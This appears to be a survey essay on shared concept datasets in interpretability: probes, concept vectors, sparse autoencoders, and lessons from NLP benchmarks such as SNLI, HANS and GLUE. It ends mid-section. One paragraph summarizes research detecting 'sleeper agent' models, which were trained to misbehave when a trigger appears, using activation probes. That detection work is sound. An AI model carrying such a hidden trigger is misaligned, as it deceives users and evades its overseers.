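# Shared concept datasets in interpretability research: what standardization gains and how it fails

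## Concept datasets, probes and the reasons for sharing them

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. One common approach starts with a concept that people can name, such as "this sentence is true" or "this photo shows stripes", and looks for something inside the network that correlates with it. This requires examples with and without the concept, which are slow to collect and label. Researchers therefore reuse one another's datasets, along with the classifiers, software and scoring schemes built around them. Reuse saves labor and makes results comparable, but it also spreads any mistake in a dataset to every paper that builds on it.

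### The basic tools

A language model is a neural network, which computes in stages called layers. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama-3-8B, an open language model, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations. Nobody can recognize a concept just by looking at these numbers, so researchers treat each activation as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space and check, for example, whether the points for true sentences lie apart from the points for false ones.

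A concept dataset is a set of inputs labeled for whether a concept is present. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built one for ambition, with 11,854 short texts. They took sentences from old books as templates and prompted a language model to imitate each template twice, once with ambition and once without. One pair is "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this". The texts are paired because, if two sentences differ only in ambition, any difference between their activations must be related to ambition. Real pairs always differ in other ways too. In this one, the ambitious sentence also contains a number and a deadline.

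A probe is a small classifier that predicts the label from the activation while the network stays frozen. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. High accuracy shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* gives the example of a probe that recovers the number of vowels in a sentence, which a language model probably has no use for.

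A concept vector is a direction in activation space that represents a concept. The weights of a linear probe can serve as one. The other common method, simple enough to do by hand, is to subtract the average activation for the negative examples from the average for the positive ones.

### A concept vector worked by hand

Shrink the activation to two numbers. Say two true sentences give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two false ones give (1, 1) and (1, −1). The mean of the true pair is (4, 1) and the mean of the false pair is (1, 0). Subtracting the second from the first leaves the concept vector, (3, 1). To score an activation, multiply it by the vector entry by entry and add:

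| Sentence | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| true | (3, 1) | 3×3 + 1×1 = 10 |
| true | (5, 1) | 5×3 + 1×1 = 16 |
| false | (1, 1) | 1×3 + 1×1 = 4 |
| false | (1, −1) | 1×3 − 1×1 = 2 |

The class means score 13 and 3. A threshold of 8, midway between them, classifies all four sentences correctly.

The usual summary of such a result is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. There are four true-false pairs here, and the true sentence scores higher in each, so the AUROC is 1. A third false sentence at (4, 0) would score 12, above the true sentence at 10 and below the one at 16. Five of the six pairs would then be in order, for an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but can mislead anyone who wants to classify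 sentences with one. If the extra sentence were instead a true one at (1, 3), it would score 6, above both original false sentences. The AUROC would still be 1, but the threshold of 8 would reject the sentence.

The recipe is crude, but it can work very well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues applied it to "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. They took the mean activation for an assistant answering "yes" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted the mean for one answering "no". None of their examples contained the trigger or the bad behavior, yet the resulting scores picked out triggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues explain that the activations for triggered and untriggered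 inputs lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. A near-perfect AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents the concept it is named after.

In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of the same vector to the activation while the model runs, so that h becomes h + αv. In the toy case, adding half of (3, 1) to the false sentence at (1, 1) gives (2.5, 1.5), which scores 9 and crosses the threshold. Adding a positive multiple of the vector always raises the score, but only an experiment can show whether the model then behaves as if the sentence were true. If it does, that is evidence that the direction influences the output, which no probe score can provide, though it doesn't show how the influence works.

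A sparse autoencoder (SAE) comes at the problem from the other end and needs no labels for its training. It is a second network that turns an activation x into a much longer list h, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from h. In the basic version, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) set it out in *SAEBench*, the two steps are

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D h + b_D,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and the W's and b's are numbers that training adjusts. Training makes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁ as small as it can. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in h, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Each column of W_D is a direction in activation space, and the hope is that each direction matches one concept. Labels return as soon as anyone wants to check that hope. Karvonen and colleagues take a labeled concept,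 find the entry of h whose average differs most between positive and negative examples, and measure how well that entry alone predicts the label. So even the label-free method ends up in front of a concept dataset.

### From Broden to probing suites

The practice of measuring many networks against one labeled collection took a recognizable form in computer vision with *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which merged five existing image collections into Broden, the "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset". Broden covers 1,197 visual concepts, from colors and textures to objects and scenes, most of them labeled pixel by pixel. Merging the collections required decisions about labels. For example, a pixel that one source had labeled "left front cat leg" became "cat", "leg" and, through an automatic color labeler, "black".

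Bau and colleagues could use Broden to score how closely any single unit of an image network matched a concept. They found the level that the unit's activation exceeds in only 0.5% of image locations, marked the regions above that level, and compared them with the outlined regions for each concept. They scored the match by intersection over union, which is the area the two have in common divided by the area they cover together. A unit that scored above 0.04 counted as a detector for the concept. The scores were "comparable across networks". When Bau and colleagues rotated one layer's activations at random, which preserves all the information in them, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. This contradicted earlier work, which had held that single units were no more meaningful than random mixtures of units.

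Concept activation vectors, introduced a few months later, took nearly the opposite approach. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wanted users to define their own concepts, with as few as 30 pictures from a search engine. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of striped images, for example, from those of random images, and took the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the concept's vector. They then measured the fraction of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's "zebra" output. Because a random set of pictures also yields a vector, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and discarded any concept whose results were inconsistent. They still drew on Broden for some of their concepts.

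Language research got its standard set in 2018, when Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues released ten probing tasks in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*. The tasks cover properties such as sentence length, the depth of the grammatical tree and the tense of the main verb, and each has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 each for validation and testing. The researchers hoped the tasks would become "a standard way to study the linguistic properties of sentence embeddings", and by June of that year *Evaluation of sentence embeddings in downstream and linguistic probing tasks* (2018) had reused all ten. Later suites are much larger. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled 113 yes-or-no datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) compiled 337 public datasets into 44,387 texts for 94 concepts in *RepBench*.

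### What researchers pass on

Labeled texts or images are the most basic thing to share, but they come with several choices already made. Researchers who download the ambition dataset get one written definition of ambition, one prompted classifier's labels (over 90% accurate on at least 360 hand-labeled examples) and one idea of what the absence of ambition looks like. They still choose the model, layer and probe.

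A ready-made probe or vector also fixes those choices. It fits one model, and usually one layer of that model. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, compared difference-of-means vectors for 17 concepts in 29 models across the layers where each concept forms. The average cosine between the vectors at the first and last of these layers was 0.285, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A vector from one layer can therefore be a poor match for the same concept at the layer another user studies. Such releases are still common. For example, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) promises both an enlarged concept dataset and trained steering vectors.

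Stored activations lie in between. Several of Karvonen and colleagues' measurements need only the SAE and saved activations, so nobody has to run the language model again. The user can fit any probe to the stored activations but cannot change the texts, the layer or the token. Kantamneni and colleagues use the last token because the model has processed the whole input by then. The choice matters because an average over all tokens would be a different measurement.

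*LangFIR* (2026), a method for steering a model between languages, saves a great deal of engineering by loading its SAEs from one public library and making its interventions through another. Shared software also spreads default settings. The 0.5% and 0.04 thresholds from 2017 reappear unchanged in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), which also uses Broden. Bau and colleagues had reported that changing the second threshold affects how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. That result supports using the default to rank networks, but not to count how many units detect something.

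A benchmark suite standardizes nearly everything except the method being tested. *SAEBench* runs eight measurements with a single script and includes over 200 SAEs for comparison. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, adds a public leaderboard. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on MIB with four teams and ten methods. The leaderboard stayed open afterward. The designers of a suite decide what counts as success, so a team that disagrees with their criteria can only choose not to take part.

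### The supporters' case

One reason to share concept datasets is that results from different papers are hard to compare. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers judge SAEs by reconstruction error and steering vectors by changes in behavior. Both can steer a model, but readers cannot use the published numbers to choose between them. Li and colleagues object that most papers create their own examples, so a difference between two papers' results may come from the examples alone. They respond with a shared set of examples that "fixes the supervision, not the extraction algorithm".

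To test whether shared datasets can replace custom ones, two published experiments were repeated with only the dataset changed. One was a search for the direction along which a chat model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Detectors built from the shared and original data had AUROCs that never differed by more than 0.0004. In the other, a steering experiment, the shared data produced 78% of the original effect. Two experiments are limited evidence, but they suggest that general-purpose data is adequate for detecting a concept and somewhat less effective for steering.

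Li and colleagues also argue for sharing many datasets per concept instead of one. They averaged activations over several benchmarks for a concept and tried to recognize the same concept, among 16, from other benchmarks. They succeeded 21% of the time with one benchmark on each side and 34% with three, where chance is about 6%. Accuracy improved for all 12 models, and pooling seems to remove some of each dataset's peculiarities. In a control experiment with all 94 concepts, however, matching by activations was correct 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.1% for a baseline that used only the words of the input, so much of what carries over from one benchmark to another may be vocabulary.

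Efficiency is the least controversial reason for sharing concept datasets. Abdelwahab and colleagues build a dataset once per concept, and after that, training a probe with a few thousand weights on any new model takes little compute. By their account, an SAE needs more than a billion training examples and has to be trained from scratch for every model.

Supporters also want a score that researchers can use to show that a method doesn't work. Image recognition and coding have public benchmarks for this. Though the benchmarks are imperfect, researchers can be a little less rigorous because a poor score will reveal a method that sounds clever but fails. Interpretability has lacked anything comparable. Nobody has a correct list of the concepts inside a language model, so, as Kantamneni and colleagues stress, there is no ground truth for evaluating an SAE. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025)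 concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they list several convincing interpretations that later proved false. Barez and colleagues also criticize the field for hand-picked examples and missing baselines.

Public tests have produced some evidence both for and against SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks the probe with the best validation score for each of 113 datasets. When they added SAE probes to a toolkit of ordinary ones, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The experiments in *MIB* also cast doubt on SAEs as a way to isolate variables already known to matter. Karvonen and colleagues found more favorable results for one variant, the Matryoshka SAE. Researchers using only the usual measures of reconstruction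 and sparsity would have rejected it, because it scored slightly worse than its rivals, but it was much better at keeping separate concepts apart.

These tests refute a narrower claim than their supporters sometimes suggest, because the labels in a concept dataset describe the text. A label records that a sentence is true or ambitious, but not whether the network represents truth or ambition at all. A method can therefore be worse than others at predicting labels and still describe the network correctly, or be better because it exploits information the network ignores. Researchers can avoid this problem by building networks whose workings they know in advance, for instance by compiling a simple program into a network's weights, as Sharkey and colleagues describe. Such networks provide a ground truth but are less realistic, since ordinary training may never produce them. *Make Mechanistic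 Interpretability Auditable* (2026) instead proposes continuous collaborative review, with tools that track which claims depend on which assumptions. This would create a public record of the field's errors but would not produce a score.

### Four ways a shared dataset can fail

The labels may be wrong. Conneau and colleagues used an automatic parser to label verb tense, and when one of them checked 200 test sentences by hand, the parser had been right on 85%. A flawless judge of tense would therefore get about 85% on that test, and a probe that copied the parser's mistakes would score higher. A high score does not rule out label errors. If the true sentence at (3, 1) in the toy example is mislabeled as false, the recomputed vector points along (5, 1) and the AUROC against the bad labels is still a perfect 1, but the new midway threshold rejects a true sentence. Tracing such errors requires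 provenance, the record of where texts and labels came from and how people changed them. Some labels cannot be right for every model. "Lie" is a belief-relative label because a lie is a statement the speaker believes false, so the same sentence may be a lie from one model and not from another.

The dataset may also contain an artifact, a feature that predicts the label but is not part of the concept. Suppose the second number in the toy activations tracks final punctuation, 1 with a period and −1 without. Both true sentences end in a period and one false sentence does not, so the "truth" vector (3, 1) is partly a period vector, and adding a period to the last false sentence doubles its score from 2 to 4. The Bau Lab page gives a more realistic example, a probe for mentions of France that actually detects "Paris". Text-only baselines help expose such artifacts. On the tense task, a classifier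 that used only word counts reached 77.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Conneau and colleagues regard this as natural redundancy, since most verbs in a sentence share a tense, and they had kept the target verbs in training and test separate. That is a fair description of English, but the result is still a problem for anyone who wants to claim that a network tracks the *main* verb. The other standard check is an out-of-distribution test, on data from a different source or of a different construction, which Sharkey and colleagues consider essential.

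A concept dataset may cover too few concepts. Broden's creators acknowledged that a unit scores badly if it responds to a sensible concept that the dataset lacks. They measured the effect by asking people whether the method's descriptions fitted the units of one network. At the highest of five layers, raters accepted 71% of the method's descriptions, against 91% of those written by humans. At the lowest, they accepted 37% against 82%, because Broden has too few colors and textures to describe what the early layers respond to. Concept datasets in general share this limit, because researchers can use them to find only the concepts that someone thought to look for and could define well enough to label.

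The remaining danger is overuse, which can mislead researchers even when the data has no flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues chose among their probes using validation data, because picking the best of many SAEs by test score could have made SAEs look better through luck alone. This precaution is harder to maintain across a field that shares one test set. Each team may test only once, but researchers collectively run hundreds of tests and remember the best results. Overuse also makes agreement between papers look like stronger evidence than it is. If ten papers report a truth direction found with the same sentences, they are closer to ten confirmations of one result than to ten separate results. If those sentences lack construct validity, meaning that they do not measure the property they are supposed to measure, all ten papers are wrong for the same reason.

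## How shared benchmarks shaped language and vision research

Language and vision researchers shared datasets long before interpretability researchers did, and they encountered most of the failures just described first. They usually shared datasets as benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what benchmark scores can justify, lists four components of a benchmark: a learning problem, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score.

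*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarking to government funders who wanted to know, after the "AI winter" of the 1980s, what their grants had bought. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had the money and authority to make benchmarks the norm. The older language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered a time when DARPA asked for no deliverables and a good demonstration made people say "Oh my God it does that?" By the early 2000s the field was too large for everybody to know everybody, and some of those researchers thought benchmarks had replaced conversation as the way to keep track of progress.

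### Half of each question was enough

SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, contains about 550,000 pairs of sentences, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. Given the premise, a model has to decide whether the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). According to one textbook, solving this task perfectly would take human-level understanding of language. SNLI's creators showed paid online workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

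In 2018, two groups showed that classifiers could often label SNLI hypotheses correctly without seeing the premises. The correct label should depend on the premise, since "the man is asleep" is true of some photos and false of others. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) used a simple classifier based only on words and pairs of neighboring words. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky et al., 2018) reported 69.0% with a neural network. On MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more varied sources, both groups scored a little above 50%, against a baseline of about 35%.

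The clues came from the workers' habits. Writing three sentences about a caption, over and over, encourages shortcuts, and the instructions seem to have suggested some. The example in the instructions used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field".

| Label | Example in the instructions | Common habit | Telltale words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "There are animals outdoors." | replace a specific word with a general one | outdoors, animal, instrument |
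| Neutral | "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." | add a reason or a detail | because, tall, sad |
| Contradiction | "The pets are sitting on a couch." | deny everything or invent another activity | nobody, sleeping, cat |

"Cat" is probably on the list because so many of the photos showed dogs. Poliak and colleagues counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody", all in contradictions. Length was also a clue, as half of the hypotheses with 12 or more words were neutral because workers made them neutral by adding information. Of the entailed hypotheses, 8.8% used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

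As Gururangan and colleagues point out, an artifact doesn't make any particular example incorrect. A sleeping man does contradict a caption about a man on a bicycle. The problem is the mix of examples, so a reviewer who checked SNLI's labels one pair at a time could have approved nearly all of them and missed it.

To measure how much the leading models relied on these clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into "easy" examples, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap probably exaggerates the effect, since the hard set contains only examples where the clues mislead, and these may be difficult for other reasons too. Still, 72.7% is more than twice what random guessing would give, so the models did use the premises, though less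 than the overall score implied.

Poliak and colleagues repeated the test on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six. On one dataset, their classifier scored 86.6%, while the best published result for models that saw both sentences was 80.6%. That dataset asks questions such as whether someone in an event was sentient, which can be answered without the premise by knowing that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. On another dataset, whose makers had swapped words automatically, the clue seems to have been bad grammar. Of 50 hypotheses that the classifier correctly labeled "not entailed", only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 correctly labeled "entailed". World knowledge is arguably part of understanding language, but spotting bad grammar is not part of inference. Researchers have to read the examples to find out which one a classifier used, because either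 can raise the score.

Removing the clues afterward is hard because it can create new ones. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that a hypothesis is entailed or neutral. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the clues across labels, or catching them while workers are still writing.

### HANS and the missing counterexamples

A premise-blind classifier can only find clues within the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models also use a shortcut involving both sentences, assuming entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples supported this rule and only 261 contradicted it. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".

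They built a test set, HANS, from such failures. HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule. Under the first, a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". Under the second, a premise entails any complete phrase within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". For each of the three rules, they wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in total.

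Four models trained on MultiNLI were tested on HANS. One was BERT, a Google language model that was then among the best available. All four were nearly perfect when the right answer was entailment, but when it was not, they mostly scored below 10%, where guessing gives 50%. BERT scored about 84% on MultiNLI but 0% on HANS examples that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

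The sentences are somewhat confusing. Online workers averaged 76% on them, though linguists scored 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether the answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), and difficulty alone should have lowered the models' scores on both answers as well. The models' lopsided scores point to the shortcut, and a single average would have hidden the difference.

McCoy and colleagues blame the models' failures on HANS mostly on the training data. Earlier work had found BERT good at matching verbs to their subjects, so it very likely had the information it needed, but little in MultiNLI rewarded using it. When they added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%, all the models did very well on HANS except one that ignores word order. They then left some sentence types out of the added data to test whether the models would generalize to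 them. Sometimes they did, but BERT scored 0% on passive sentences that were valid entailments, probably because the added examples had introduced a new artifact by including so many passives that were not.

### GLUE and its replacement

MultiNLI was also one of the nine tasks in GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, which appeared in 2018 and averaged its task results into a single score. GLUE scores rose quickly. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that the strongest simple baseline scored 63.7, OpenAI's first GPT model 72.8 and BERT 80.2. By early July 2019 the best system had reached 88.4, above the 87.1 estimated for humans without special training.

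Despite that average, the best system beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks. GLUE also included a diagnostic set of sentence pairs that experts wrote to isolate particular features of language. On this set, the models' answers had a correlation of 0.42 with the right answers, compared with 0.80 for people, and on some features the models were at or below chance. A benchmark can stop distinguishing between models well before they have the ability it is named for.

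Wang and colleagues concluded that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure and designed a harder replacement, SuperGLUE. They issued an open call for tasks and received about 30 proposals. After discarding some, they tested the rest on both BERT and people, looking for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do and systems of the time could not. They chose eight tasks, two of them from GLUE. Teams could submit at most six times a month, to limit overfitting to the hidden answers, and had to cite the original source of every dataset they used.

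The best BERT-based baseline scored 71.5 on SuperGLUE and people scored 89.8. Wang and colleagues believed the gaps would be hard to close, but they lasted less than two years. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) listed Microsoft's DeBERTa in first place with 90.3 and suggested that SuperGLUE might need replacing in turn. Choosing tasks that BERT failed left room for improvement over BERT, but it did not guarantee that closing the gap would require the broad advances in machine learning that SuperGLUE's designers anticipated.

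### An audit of stereotype benchmarks

Stereotype benchmarks try to measure something much less settled than the tasks in SNLI and GLUE, whose answers people mostly agree on. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four of these benchmarks: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and Winogender. Each consists largely of contrasting sentences, such as two that differ only in the social group they mention, and a metric that turns a model's behavior on them into a measure of stereotyping. Many concept datasets use very similar paired examples.

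The benchmarks often lacked a clear statement of what they were measuring. Blodgett and colleagues found sentence pairs in which the "stereotype" was a true description, pairs that contrasted groups that are not natural counterparts, and pairs that changed more than the group. A model may therefore prefer one sentence for reasons other than stereotyping. More data would not solve this problem, because someone must define a stereotype and its opposite before anyone can write a good pair.

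A benchmark's metric can be flawed even when its test sentences are sound. SuperGLUE included Winogender as an additional diagnostic and scored it by gender parity, which is how often a model gives the same answer when only the gender of a pronoun changes. Wang and colleagues warned that a model can get a perfect parity score by always giving the same answer. Their baselines came close to doing this. BERT scored 97.8 for parity but only 51.7% for accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. People scored 99.3 for parity, so on parity alone, a model that always gives the same answer would rank as less biased than people.

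### A few datasets from a few institutions

Flaws like these matter more when everyone uses the same datasets. Koch and colleagues measured how concentrated dataset use was, using Papers With Code, a community-maintained catalog that linked papers to the datasets they used. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks from 2015 to 2020. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if the task's papers use all its datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one.

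Suppose papers have used a task's four datasets 7, 1, 1 and 1 times. If the absolute difference between each dataset and every other is counted in both directions, the six differences that involve the popular dataset are 6 each and the rest are 0, for a total of 36. Dividing this by twice the number of datasets times the total number of uses (2 × 4 × 10 = 80) gives 0.45, and the correction for small samples multiplies that by 4/3 to give 0.60. The median for real tasks in 2020 was also 0.60, though most of them had many more datasets. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 over the period.

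The trend toward concentration was weaker for language tasks, where some statistical models showed a rise and others a fall. Language research was still concentrated on a small share of datasets. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), which used the same catalog, found that the most popular 10% of language datasets had appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined. In computer vision, the top 5% had appeared in as many papers as the other 95%.

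Researchers also often used datasets made for other tasks. In half of the vision tasks, such datasets accounted for at least 71.9% of dataset uses. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used a dataset designed for image generation. In most tasks, the majority of datasets were made for the task itself, but researchers used them less. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for over half of all uses in the catalog.

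Koch and colleagues do not call all of this bad. Some datasets are too expensive for most groups to make, and a community has to concentrate on a benchmark for a while to establish whether it is any good. The second argument assumes that heavy use exposes errors, which it often does only slowly. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, give the example of Iris, a small table of flower measurements used in many papers and courses. Iris had been in use for years before someone noticed that several versions had different measurements for the same flowers. Published accuracies on Iris may therefore not be comparable, even though researchers used a shared dataset to make them so.

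### Fast progress or a narrow field

Donoho (2024), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, makes the best-known case that shared benchmarks were worth it. He attributes the speed of fields like machine learning to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that anyone can rerun, and competing on public challenges with an agreed score. Together these create what he calls "frictionless reproducibility", in which researchers can check and extend one another's work with very little effort. Koch and colleagues are more critical but grant much of this, noting that poorer groups can use data they could never have collected, and that a community with an agreed score can see whether a method works without waiting for slow peer review.

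ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, is the usual example. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma until striking results on a benchmark people already understood changed minds. He thinks that without such benchmarks, the change might have come many years later or not at all. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". They have always looked dubious by the standards of statistics, since machine learning researchers put their test data on the internet instead of keeping it locked away.

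Critics mostly accept that the scores went up and object to what people concluded from them. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its title from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The paper compares benchmarks of "general" ability to that museum, since any dataset is a finite selection made for some purpose. GLUE and SuperGLUE are among its main examples. Their creators described them as a "general-purpose evaluation of language understanding", and researchers came to treat a score on a handful of English tasks as a marker of progress for the whole field. The HANS results support this criticism, because they showed that BERT, a leading system on GLUE, could not tell who had called whom in a sentence.

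Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, draw on interviews and computational analysis to argue that benchmarking pushed AI research into an "epistemic monoculture" of ever-larger deep learning models and away from work on explainability, ethical harms and energy use. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, summarizes how this happens. If only a record score earns a prestigious publication, researchers are safest making small improvements to a proven method. Support vector machines, Bayesian networks and several other approaches faded quickly after about 2014, and Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks that suited methods that improve with scale.

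That last piece of evidence is ambiguous. The older methods may have faded because the benchmarks were narrow, or because deep learning was better at most things people wanted to do. Nobody can test this by rerunning the 2010s with different benchmarks. Koch and Peterson themselves regard the monoculture's success as a serious challenge to the belief that science needs open-ended exploration to progress. The two camps mainly disagree about the value of the research that didn't happen, which leaderboards don't measure.

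### What a good benchmark needs

Some of the most useful criticism has come from people who build benchmarks. Samuel Bowman led the creation of SNLI, was an author of the paper that exposed its artifacts, and helped design SuperGLUE. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021), Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria:

- Good performance on the benchmark should imply robust performance on the task it represents.
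- The labels should be accurate and unambiguous.
- The test should be large and difficult enough to detect the differences between models that matter.
- The benchmark should reveal harmful social biases and should not reward models for having them.

They argue that most benchmarks of the time failed these criteria. SNLI clearly failed the first, and the stereotype benchmarks had trouble with the first and the last. SuperGLUE shows why the third matters. One of its eight tasks has just 146 test questions. If a model gets 90% of them right, the standard error of its score is about 2.5 percentage points. Six more correct answers on that task would raise the overall SuperGLUE score by half a point, which was DeBERTa's entire lead over the human baseline.

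Bowman and Dahl are also skeptical of the popular remedy of collecting only examples that current models get wrong. This makes a benchmark harder but not necessarily a better measure of the task. It can also tie the benchmark to the weaknesses of whichever model was used to select the examples.

More recent reviews have shifted from the quality of test questions to the claims people base on them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* covers the use of benchmarks in sciences outside machine learning, where researchers use prediction scores to address questions such as whether people's life outcomes are unpredictable. A low score could mean that lives are unpredictable, that the dataset lacks the right variables, or that nobody has found the right method yet. Researchers can rank methods on a leaderboard without knowing which explanation is correct.

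*Position* (2026), which argues that ideas rather than scores should be central to machine learning research, questions whether even the rankings are reliable. It cites evidence that the choice of test set can matter more than anything about the methods, and that changing the random seed can produce differences as large as the reported gains. It proposes that researchers instead judge each idea by experiments tailored to it. HANS shows that this can work well, since it tested one hypothesis and produced a clear answer. But if every group designs its own experiments, results from different papers become hard to compare again.

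### From scoring answers to defining concepts

Much of this applies directly to concept datasets. Writers who produce positive and negative examples on request will fall into habits, and a probe can learn those habits. The text-only baseline, which classifies the examples without access to the model, is similar to hiding the premise in SNLI. A further check, based on HANS, is to collect examples on which the concept and the suspected artifact disagree and report the accuracy for each label separately. Other checks are specific to probes, such as control tasks, which give a probe arbitrary labels to learn.

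Concept datasets differ from benchmarks mainly in that their labels define what researchers are looking for, as well as being used to score a model's answers. SNLI's artifacts made models look better than they were. This was a serious error, but it affected the scores and not the meaning of "entailment". Anyone who computed a "contradiction vector" from SNLI's hypotheses would get one that partly represented sleeping, cats and the word "nobody". Other researchers might then steer with that vector, or look for it in other models, and call it contradiction.

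A benchmark score can fail to reveal errors in a dataset's documentation, as one of the datasets that Longjohn and colleagues discuss shows. German Credit, a set of bank records from 1994, came with documentation that mixed up the categories of eight variables. Anyone who followed it would take renters for homeowners, and homeowners for people who live rent-free. A classifier that treats the codes as unordered categories predicts bad loans equally well whether the names are right or wrong. But the wrong names mislead anyone who wants to know why it predicts a bad loan, and interpretability research is intended for those people. A corrected version of the dataset has existed since 2019.

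Saturation is also easier to recognize in a benchmark than in a concept dataset. GLUE clearly stopped being useful once models passed the human baseline, and its makers replaced it. A concept dataset on which every probe scores 0.99 still yields a vector, so its users have no comparable reason to retire it. Low scores are harder to interpret for concept datasets as well. A low score on SNLI means the model is bad at that task, but a low probe score on ambition could mean that the model doesn't represent ambition, that the researcher picked the wrong layer, or that the examples are poor. People can show that the SNLI task is possible by doing it themselves, but they can't check in this way whether a concept can be read from a set of activations.

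Benchmarks also define things, so the contrast is not absolute. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2021) observes that a dataset implicitly determines which problem practitioners solve. ImageNet's makers wanted to test object recognition, but they allowed only one label per photo and chose it largely by asking workers whether a given object was visible. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how the field uses data, explains that this produced odd labels for photos with several objects, where the "right" answer could be something in the background.

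Their most troubling example is a dataset that labeled photos of faces by sexual orientation. A model trained on it did better than chance, which seemed to show that orientation is visible in a face. An audit found that the model had picked up on stereotypical choices in grooming and self-presentation. Paullada and colleagues conclude that a model can learn a mapping that isn't meaningful, and that a good score can make a spurious task look legitimate. Likewise, a successful probe for ambition can make it look as if the network represents ambition.

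## Which concept datasets are reused and where they came from

The harm a flawed concept dataset can do depends on how many researchers use it. That number has been counted in one branch of interpretability research, the study of concept bottleneck models. These models first estimate which named concepts an input has, then predict a label from those estimates. A model that screens for skin cancer might estimate whether a lesion has dots and streaks, then use those estimates to predict whether it is a melanoma. A doctor who disagrees about the streaks can correct that one concept and get a new prediction. Training such a model usually requires a label for every concept in every picture, so annotating 50 concepts costs about 50 times as much as annotating one. Few datasets have these labels, and researchers share the ones that exist.

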